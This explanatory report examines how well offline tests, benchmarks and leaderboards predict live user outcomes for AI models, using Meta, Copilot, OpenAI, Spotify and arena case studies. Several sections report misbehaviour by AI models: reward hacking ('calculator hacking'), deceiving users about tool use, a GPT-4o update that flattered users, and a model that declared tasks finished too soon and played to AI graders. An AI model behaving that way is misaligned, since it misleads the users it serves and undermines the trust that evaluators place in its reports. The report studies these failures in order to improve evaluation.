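Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting model, and r is the correlation between proxy and target under that model. For a chatbot, χ² is the average of p_new/p_old − 1 over the trained model's answers, so it grows quickly if the model starts to write answers it would almost never have written before. If r is 0.9, a model that gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy at a χ² of 2 must gain at least 0.43 on the target. If it gains 1.5 at a χ² of 16, the lower limit is −0.27, so the target may have fallen.

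Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a chatbot, with a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model scored 16.37 on the true objective. Training without any penalty lowered the score to 9.16. At the best strength tested for each penalty, training with the usual penalty on KL divergence raised it to 16.81, and training with a penalty based on χ² raised it to 16.94. They could find those strengths because their true objective was easy to measure, but a developer whose target is users' satisfaction would need live tests to do the same.

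## Can tests run before release predict live experiments with users?

Offline tests can predict the direction of some live results, especially when the product versions being compared differ a lot and the team has calibrated the test against past experiments. They are much less reliable when the versions are similar.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li and colleagues checked offline forecasts for an AI assistant against live A/B tests. They made 489 comparisons from 27 experiments, each between a candidate and the version it might replace (the control). The candidates ranged from new model checkpoints to changes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

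### How Meta forecasts engagement

Meta's test uses a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict whether a user will start another session within six hours. Each candidate model replies to the same 4,832 test cases, and the classifier scores the replies. The raw score is the candidate's average score minus the control's.

A formula fitted to earlier experiments then turns the raw score into a predicted change in engagement over seven days:

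predicted change = d·(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

The z's are four facts known before launch, the β's are fitted weights, and d adjusts for the length of the experiment. One z is the raw score, and another records whether the candidate's capability tier is higher than, lower than or equal to the control's. The other two appear to be answer length and the amount of formatting. Li and colleagues call the result the composite. They have not published the weights, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce it.

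For such a forecast to work, three links have to hold:

- **From label to outcome.** The event that the classifier predicts has to represent what the experiment measures. This link is doubtful here, since a user may return within six hours because the first answer was wrong.
- **From classifier to behaviour.** The classifier has to respond correctly to differences between the candidates, although it learned from the replies of earlier models.
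- **From test cases to experiment.** The cases have to bring out the differences that real users will notice, and the formula has to preserve them.

Li and colleagues argue that better calibration cannot fix a failure in either of the first two links. Their audit tests the whole chain without checking those two links separately.

### Correct, wrong and withheld calls

The audit compares two intervals. The live one is the usual 95% confidence interval for the change in engagement. For the offline one, the researchers draw 10,000 random samples from the test cases and see how much the forecast varies. If the offline interval lies entirely above or below zero, the test makes a call. Otherwise it withholds one. Here are six invented comparisons:

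| Comparison | Offline interval | Live interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 to +1.5 | +0.2 to +1.8 | Correct call |
| 2 | −1.2 to −0.4 | −2.0 to −0.6 | Correct call |
| 3 | +0.3 to +1.1 | −1.5 to −0.1 | Wrong direction |
| 4 | +0.2 to +0.9 | −0.3 to +1.1 | False alarm |
| 5 | −0.2 to +0.6 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Withheld, and missed a change |
| 6 | −0.4 to +0.3 | −0.5 to +0.7 | Withheld, with no clear change to find |

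Precision is the share of calls that are correct, here two out of four. Recall is the share of clear live changes that the test called correctly, also two out of four. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls + clear live changes)

In this example it is 4/8, or 50%. A wrong-direction call adds to both totals in the denominator, so it counts twice as much as a false alarm or a missed change. Some false alarms may not be real errors. In comparison 4, for example, most of the live interval is above zero, so a larger experiment might have confirmed the call.

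On 286 earlier comparisons, allowing calls based on the raw score to be withheld reduced the number in the wrong direction from 18, when every comparison required a call, to 8.

### Results on later experiments

Li and colleagues had used some of the 286 earlier comparisons to develop the formula. The fairer test is on experiments that ran after they had fixed it, which came in a batch of 90 comparisons and then a batch of 113. These are the results for the 113:

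| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | Clear live changes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw | 72 | 24 | 31 | 68 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Composite | 75 | 58 | 0 | 68 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 | 35 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 66.7% |

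The 113 comparisons contain less information than 113 independent ones would, because they come from only eight experiments and candidates in the same experiment often share a control group. One experiment supplied 36 of them. If every experiment counts equally, F1 is 63.0% for the composite and 16.0% for the raw score.

The composite also did better than five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, the composite's F1 was 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the raw score and 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0% for the other five. The 46.7% and 45.8% figures are approximate because the researchers had to read those results from screenshots. The five evaluators may still be useful for finding bad answers, but they predicted engagement poorly.

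### When the raw score pointed the wrong way

Nearly all of the composite's advantage came from comparisons between capability tiers. The batch of 90 included 22 such comparisons. Engagement fell in all of them, as the composite predicted, whereas the raw score predicted a rise each time.

The composite did so because its formula included the tier. When Li and colleagues removed the tier, all 22 calls were wrong again. When they kept only the tier and borrowed the composite's interval widths, F1 for the whole batch was 97.8%, higher than the composite's 77.2%. The formula had overridden the classifier's judgement of these models without improving it.

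In the earlier experiments, 57 of the classifier's 64 calls between tiers had been correct. But in the eight comparisons where it predicted the largest gains, none of its seven calls was correct, and six were in the wrong direction. All 22 raw scores in the later batch were also unusually high. A team that had checked its most optimistic forecasts separately could have anticipated the problem.

Within a tier, the composite's F1 was only 3.7 points higher than the raw score's. When the researchers resampled whole experiments, the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so it may not be real. The batch of 90 had 68 comparisons within a tier, and only one showed a clear live change. The composite made 12 calls on these comparisons, and none was correct. Over both batches, the composite's F1 within a tier was 56.8%, compared with 54.8% for the raw score.

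This matters because Meta uses the composite mainly to choose which checkpoints and system prompts to test live, and most of those choices are within a tier. None of the composite's 54 within-tier predictions was in the wrong direction, but 29 of them predicted a change that the live experiment could not confirm. These results support using the test to decide what to try first, but they give little reason to prefer the composite to the simpler raw score for this purpose.

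The classifier adds information in some cases. On 84 earlier comparisons, the F1 was 48.2% for the tier alone, 63.9% for the classifier alone, 77.7% for both together, and 87.3% for the full composite.

The evidence is also limited to one assistant at one company, and Li and colleagues decided to separate the tiers after seeing the results. They studied only candidates that received a live experiment, so they cannot tell how many good candidates the test would have screened out. Even a perfect forecast would predict only engagement, which can rise when an assistant needlessly prolongs conversations.

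### Fewer conversations, followed for longer

Li and colleagues also studied which test cases work best. An LLM judge read complete past conversations and identified the critical turns, where a better reply could most change the user's progress. For example, it would rate a request that depends on earlier context higher than a greeting.

On 130 comparisons from six experiments, 100 cases chosen this way gave an F1 of 66.3%, while 100 random cases from the same pool of 5,000 gave 32.4%. The advantage fell to 15.3 points with 500 cases and 2.9 points with 1,000. These figures are based on a more lenient way of scoring calls, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

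The researchers then let another language model play the user and continue each conversation. With 1,000 critical cases, the results were:

| Simulated user turns | F1 | Precision in picking the best candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 76.2% | 77.8% |

Three or four turns worked best. Longer simulations may do worse because the simulated user behaves less and less like a real one, and because more conversations exceed the classifier's length limit.

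For the same number of scored replies, following each conversation for more turns worked better than adding conversations. Scoring 1,000 cases once gave an F1 of 68.2%. Following 250 cases for three more turns, which also takes 1,000 scores, gave 79.8%, slightly higher than the 77.6% from scoring all 5,000 cases once.

The researchers chose the best number of turns on the same 130 comparisons they used to report the result, which probably inflates it. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Simulation also did not fix the problem between tiers. In the batch of 90, the raw score from 1,000 critical cases with simulated turns produced 25 calls, of which none was correct and seven were in the wrong direction.

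### Code suggestions and the editor around them

Programming tools offer another test, because software can record whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, dismisses it or later deletes it. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared five offline benchmarks with live experiments on 20 candidate models that suggest edits while a programmer types. They looked at 18 pairings of an offline score with a live measure, separately for two generations of the model, and found no statistically significant relationship after correcting for the number of tests.

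The benchmarks may still be useful. Most pairings had only eight to ten experiments per generation, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The candidates had also already passed offline screening, which narrows the range of scores.

One benchmark replays recorded editing sessions and compares the model's suggestions with ones that people have labelled good or bad. Users dismissed more suggestions from candidates with higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60 in the two generations. The correlations with accepted suggestions were only 0.25 and 0.05. A model that makes more suggestions may score higher on the benchmark but also interrupt people more.

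Another benchmark uses situations in which a programmer had accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion. Given what happened, an LLM judge predicts whether the programmer would accept the new model's suggestion. Models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have their suggestions dismissed less often in live use (rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45). But the ratio did not predict how much suggested code people kept, with correlations close to zero in the first generation and negative in the second.

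Changes to the editor could also reverse a live result. When Gong and colleagues replaced the existing models with their final candidate, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions. When they introduced the same candidate along with four changes to how the editor handles suggestions, dismissals fell by 10.1%. Both results were only just statistically significant. In a separate comparison using the same model, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22.4%. An offline test of only the model's answers would not measure these effects.

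Offline tests can predict live results when the change is narrow. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) tested a filter that hides code completions the user is unlikely to want. Live experiments confirmed the offline findings, including the drawback. Users accepted a larger share of the completions they saw, but less of their code came from completions. To the researchers' surprise, a second model, which decides when to request a completion, did not significantly reduce the number of completions generated.

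The choice of score can also determine whether offline and live results agree. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks tools that comment on proposed changes to code. Its offline test uses 50 changes for which experts listed the real problems. Its live data covers more than 500,000 changes and records how developers responded to the comments. The offline and live rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for precision, which falls when a tool makes many low-value comments, but −0.05 for F1, which also counts the problems a tool misses. Each project used only one tool, and the live data does not come from a randomised experiment, so differences between projects may have affected the rankings.

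### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI had more success forecasting how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's reply in each with one from the new model. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

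When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model. This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would be the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

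The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, particularly in how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

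This forecast was easier to make than Meta's because the same grader measured the same behaviour before and after release, so the label matched the outcome. Han and colleagues' predictor of "love" reactions, whose correlation with live results was 0.95, had a similar advantage. Meta's composite had to predict engagement over a week from whether users returned within six hours. Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns in their early experiments, perhaps because their graders scored only the final reply.

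### Asking a language model what people will click

A more ambitious approach is to replace users with a language model and ask it how people would respond to each version of a product. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried this at Spotify with Upworthy's old headline experiments. They used 417 tests in which visitors saw one of two headlines for the same article, only one of which was a question. On average, question headlines lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points.

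The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict the click rate of each headline ten times and averaged the answers. They then tried to correct the predictions with three statistical models fitted to real clicks, always leaving out the test they were predicting:

| Method | Estimated effect, in percentage points | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without correction | −0.045 | 39% |
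| Linear regression | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The uncorrected predictions got the sign of the effect right but put it at less than half its real size. A team that acts only on effects of at least 0.1 points would have wrongly ignored it. Estimates from boosted trees and random forests, which can fit curved relationships, differed from the real effect by no more than chance could explain. Persson and colleagues write that these methods close the gap, but the best estimate is still about a third below the real effect.

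Part of the shortfall can come from randomness in the model's answers. If a linear correction learns from noisy predictions, it gives them too little weight, and it recovers only this fraction of the true effect:

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

V is the variance in the model's average predictions that baseline characteristics do not explain, σ² is the variance of the random noise in a single answer, and K is the number of answers averaged. If V is 1 and σ² is 3, R is 0.25 with one answer and 0.77 with ten. In the Upworthy data, most of the improvement came from the first few answers.

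Averaging cannot help if the model is wrong about what people want. The correction is valid only under two conditions. The first, Prentice's standard from medicine, requires the prediction to capture the headline's whole effect on clicks. The second, comparability, requires the relation between predicted and real clicks to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. A team can look for violations in past data. When the researchers fitted their corrections to the earliest 80% of the tests and checked them on the rest, the linear correction failed and the other two passed. But checks on past experiments cannot show that the conditions hold for a new kind of change.

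Headlines are also close to an ideal case, as Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what makes headlines attractive, and Upworthy ran thousands of similar tests. A company that wants to try a new pricing scheme or page layout has much less data for calibrating predictions, though it would gain the most from avoiding a live test. Spotify therefore suggests using the predictions to discard weak ideas and still testing the rest in a live experiment.

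The study also estimated an average over 417 tests. Predicting which headline will win a particular test is harder, and a product team usually has to make that kind of prediction.

### When the live experiment is too small

HyperWrite, a company that sells a writing assistant, chose its language model by measuring how many new users paid. OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion* (2025), a guide by HyperWrite's lead engineer, describes the experiment. New users were randomly assigned a model, reached a message limit and then saw an offer to upgrade. HyperWrite wanted a cheaper replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not lose sales:

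| Model | New users | Paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (control) | 4,550 | 42 | 0.92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4,513 | 58 | 1.29% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4,557 | 45 | 0.99% |

HyperWrite would have rejected GPT-4.1 if 32 or fewer of its users had paid, and GPT-4.1 mini if 33 or fewer had, but both models passed. The guide says offline benchmarks had not predicted which models would lead people to subscribe, but it gives no benchmark scores, so readers cannot check how much the benchmark and subscription results differed. OpenAI also had an interest in publishing a test in which its own model did well.

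The live result is uncertain. GPT-4.1's rate was 39% higher than Claude's, but if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in ten. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% fewer sales than Claude to 50% more. HyperWrite designed the test to have a 60% chance of detecting a 30% drop in sales, so a model that caused such a drop would still have passed 40% of the time.

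HyperWrite accepted this risk because testing more users would have taken more time and money. But an experiment of this size is too noisy to show whether an offline test predicts live results, since the test and the experiment could easily disagree by chance. HyperWrite would have needed about 126,000 new users for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop in sales, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

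## Which models scored well and then disappointed their users?

Three prominent releases scored well and then drew complaints from users, and the scores were misleading for a different reason each time. In April 2025, Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one people had voted for. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that same month pleased users in the short run by flattering them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at hard, clearly specified tasks, but many of the people who have written about it find it unpleasant to work with, which most of its benchmarks do not measure.

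### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta heavily promoted Maverick's second place on the arena leaderboard. It had earned that place with what it called an "experimental chat version", but released a different version. The Decoder (2025) reported that testers soon found Maverick did much worse on other platforms than on the arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. When the arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

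The arena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), the arena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

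Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, gave another reason for the mixed reports, writing that the companies running the released model needed several days to get their software working properly. He also denied that Meta had trained the model on test questions.

Users received a different model from the one tested in the arena, which was probably the main cause of their complaints, although software problems may explain some of the early ones. Even a perfect test of the arena model would not have predicted their experience.

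The experimental version's style also seems to have helped it. It fell from second place to fifth under style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The adjustment may not cover a cheerful tone or emoticons, so style could still have contributed to the fifth-place rank.

The released version was better than its rank suggests. Neighbouring models often had nearly equal ratings, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used. On the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, Maverick scored 49, slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But scores on that index also depended on which answer formats the firm accepted. When it began to accept answers in the form "The best answer is A", Maverick rose only to 50, but Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43.

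Maverick had a more serious weakness with long documents. It answered 28.1% of questions about 120,000-token stories correctly, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The arena could hardly have detected this, because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English.

### Choosing the best of many private entries

Meta had tested unreleased models on the arena before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 on the main leaderboard in March 2025 and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, while academic laboratories had none. The researchers concluded that only some developers knew they could test several versions at once. Developers did not have to publish these results, so they could release the version with the best score.

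If Meta picked the experimental Maverick from among its 27 models, Maverick's rating was also subject to the winner's curse. To see how much a developer can gain this way, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck.

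With 27 identical copies and independent errors of the same size, the highest-rated copy's rating would be about 22 points too high on average, equivalent to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%. This excess should shrink if the arena keeps collecting votes after publication.

A developer gains more when the versions differ. The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality, and choosing the better version is reasonable. The ranking becomes unfair when one developer can choose among dozens of versions and another enters only one.

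The paper is less clear about how large the advantage is in general. One passage puts the simulated gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points, and another puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. The two figures cannot both describe the same simulation, because testing more versions cannot lower the expected best score. If ratings are normally distributed, the first figure implies an average gap of about 73 points between two versions, and the second about 30. The gaps in the two real experiments were 17 and 38 points, which fits the second figure better, though two pairs are very little evidence.

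Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The investigation began with Cohere's complaint about unequal treatment of models like its own. These ties are a reason to check the paper's interpretation carefully, but the count of private entries and the test with identical copies do not depend on that interpretation.

### What developers can learn from arena prompts

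Entering more models in the arena also gives a developer more data. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the model receives there, while one that relies on another company's servers may have to request the data and can get only 20% of it.

Singh and colleagues studied about two million comparisons involving 243 models. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. One reason is that the arena showed some models much more often. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, while the highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

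Developers can use old prompts to prepare for new ones because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To find out what such data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixes with different shares of arena data. They then compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

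| Share of arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. The paper presents this as a conservative estimate, since the researchers did not tune the mix and large companies have far more data. But the experiment used an LLM judge, so it does not show how much the model would have gained in real arena votes.

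Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well on the arena without becoming better in general. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because there is little reason to expect training on conversations to improve scores on exam questions. The model may also have become better at answering open-ended requests outside the arena, which the experiment did not test.

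The paper's last criticism is that the arena stopped showing some models to voters. It had officially retired 47 models, but the researchers found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others, a modest difference. The larger problem is that prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the arena early never gets credit for it, although its old results still affect the ratings of models it competed against.

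In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four. This shows that withdrawing a model can distort a ranking, but not how many places on the real leaderboard were wrong.

Singh and colleagues asked the arena to publish every score, including those from private tests, and to limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. They also asked it to retire models evenly, publish a full list of retired models, and choose which models to show voters based on how uncertain their ratings were. Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the arena responded to the paper in several ways.

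After the dispute over Maverick, the arena had already promised to update its policies to prevent similar confusion. But the site, now called Arena, lets developers test unreleased versions privately, so it does not seem to have adopted the proposal to publish every score.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Maverick's users got a different model from the one the voters had seen. OpenAI did test the version of GPT-4o that it released, and users in a live experiment liked it.

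OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

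Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use in a small A/B test suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI attributes this to some testers being more concerned about the change in tone and style.

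OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had instructed models to avoid it in its published guidelines for model behavior. But none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company therefore had to choose between good scores and a few testers' vague doubts, and it trusted the scores.

### How a new reward can tip the balance

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially thought that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

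An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the reward based on thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.9:

| Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Frankness |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | Frankness |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.78 | Flattery |

If two changes each had the same effect as moving 0.2 of the weight, they would pass when tested separately but fail when combined. A developer would notice the failure only by testing the combined model for flattery.

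A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give one when an answer is correct or when it agrees with them. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. An outside annotator has no personal stake in whether the model praises someone else's business plan.

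Lambert considers the episode a fairly ordinary case of overoptimisation. This is plausible, and Meta's experiment with "love" reactions showed that training on users' approval can make a model less helpful. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-based reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much that reward contributed. The company also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

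Some people suspected that OpenAI had deliberately made the model flattering to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees, partly because people who train model behavior at several labs said they had more urgent concerns than retention. Their account is not independent evidence, but a failure to measure flattery is enough to explain what happened.

### Why the live test looked good

The A/B test failed mainly because it measured approval. A user who is told that a bad idea is good may give the answer a thumbs-up, prefer it to a more critical one and return the next day, all of which would have counted in the new version's favour. The test was also not independent of training, because thumbs-up ratings were now part of the reward as well as a measure of success.

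Serious harm may also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. Suppose 2% of conversations are about an important personal decision and the new version encourages a bad choice in a tenth of those, or 0.2% of all conversations. Even if every one of those users complained, a slightly higher approval rate in the other conversations could offset their complaints in the average. With about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a problem of that frequency would still affect many people.

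A larger experiment of the same length would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers in the first few days, but the company needed to know whether the answers were good for them. Some effects, such as growing reliance on the model's approval, take longer to appear. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

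After the full release, people could describe the problem in words, which they could not do with thumbs ratings. They also used the model in far more kinds of conversation. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, the favourable averages may have been accurate, but they were the wrong basis for deciding whether to release the model to everyone.

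OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when A/B results were good. It said it would give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to improve its offline tests and live experiments, put more emphasis on long-term satisfaction, and explain each update's known limitations more clearly.

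These changes address the failure, but it is still difficult to judge when testers' doubts should block a release. The testers were right about this update, though OpenAI has not said how often they had similar doubts about versions that turned out well. If they often did, blocking a release over every doubt would also keep good models from users.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's scores

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, together with a cheaper model, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for users' hardest projects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, although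 Fable's result left out nine tasks. On a test of scientific work, Astra beat its predecessor by nine points.

Most independent tests ranked it as one of the two strongest models available. Artificial Analysis placed it second on its overall index in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues placed it first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

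| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis overall index | 62 | 65 |
| Interactive 3D design, rated by people | 1,318 | 1,271 |
| Robotics | 79 | 75 |
| GDPx | 19.3% | 16.4% |

The lead on the overall index also depended on the effort setting. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable scores 62, the same as Astra, when Fable runs one effort level below its maximum.

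Astra's overall score was five points higher than its predecessor's, but its score on Artificial Analysis' index for programming agents did not improve. Sol lost three points on that index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. On a test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, was 59%.

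### What people complained about

Early testers said Astra got stuck in unproductive loops, declared tasks finished too soon and gave confusing answers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 collected several harsh reviews in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The entrepreneur Matt Shumer called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its release. Theo Browne, who has a large following among programmers, wrote a long post about hating it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and strange.

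Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first but call OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on release day that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

The best-supported explanation is that the benchmarks measured something different from what users wanted. A benchmark task usually comes with complete instructions and a fixed way to grade the result, while a user at work may make a vague request, change it halfway through, and need to understand what the model has done. A model that handles such requests badly can still get an excellent benchmark score for its finished work.

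A benchmark that seems to cover the complaint may measure something else. Astra scored 37.6% on GDPx's alignment tasks, about four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in health care and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz considers the model badly aligned, but he was judging how well it followed users' intentions.

Programmers could have partly predicted their disappointment from the scores. An overall index can rise because a model gets better at science, even if it gets no better at programming. Someone who looked only at the programming index would not have expected an improvement.

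Training may also have made the problem worse. Mowshowitz believes Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, and Kan and colleagues blame very heavy reinforcement learning and poor fine-tuning examples. Both explanations fit overoptimisation, but they are outsiders' guesses, and OpenAI has not described the training process in enough detail to check them.

### How representative are the complaints?

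Mowshowitz found that most of the feedback on Astra was negative. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 described the first developers' opinions as sharply divided and thought some of the criticism unfair (*GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, 2026). Neither had a random sample of users, and people with strong opinions are more likely to publish them.

Suppose that 30% of users dislike a model and are four times as likely as the rest to write about it. Then 63% of the posts will be negative, even though 70% of users are content.

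OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed improvements it made just before the launch. Eight minutes is too short to evaluate a model properly, so Shumer's verdict was presumably based on earlier access. If OpenAI is right, the public got a better version than some reviewers had tried, the reverse of Maverick's problem. But Mowshowitz was still reporting mostly negative feedback ten days later, and Altman's concession was about the models that OpenAI had released.

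Kan and colleagues argue that the complaints reflect manner more than ability, because most people who post about models do not give them problems hard enough to show the difference. They cite Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which some users called the best model in the world but which came sixth on GDPx with 10.1%, about half of Astra's score. They have an interest in defending their own benchmark, but their explanation is consistent with both results.

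The complaints about Astra still matter. Ability may matter most to a scientist with a difficult, well-defined problem, but someone who works with the model all day may get more done with a weaker one that understands requests and reports its progress clearly. The public evidence suggests that many experienced users disliked working with Astra. We could find out whether most users did if OpenAI published ratings from a random sample or data on how many people switched back to other models.

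### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

All three models attracted attention because something went wrong. When a model scores well and satisfies its users, few people write about how well the tests predicted that result.

Suppose that 100 models score well before release, 10 of them disappoint their users, and journalists cover six of those failures but none of the successes. Readers would know of the same six cases if 40 of the models had disappointed and journalists had missed the other 34. A developer therefore cannot tell from the number of famous failures whether 10% or 40% of high-scoring models disappoint.

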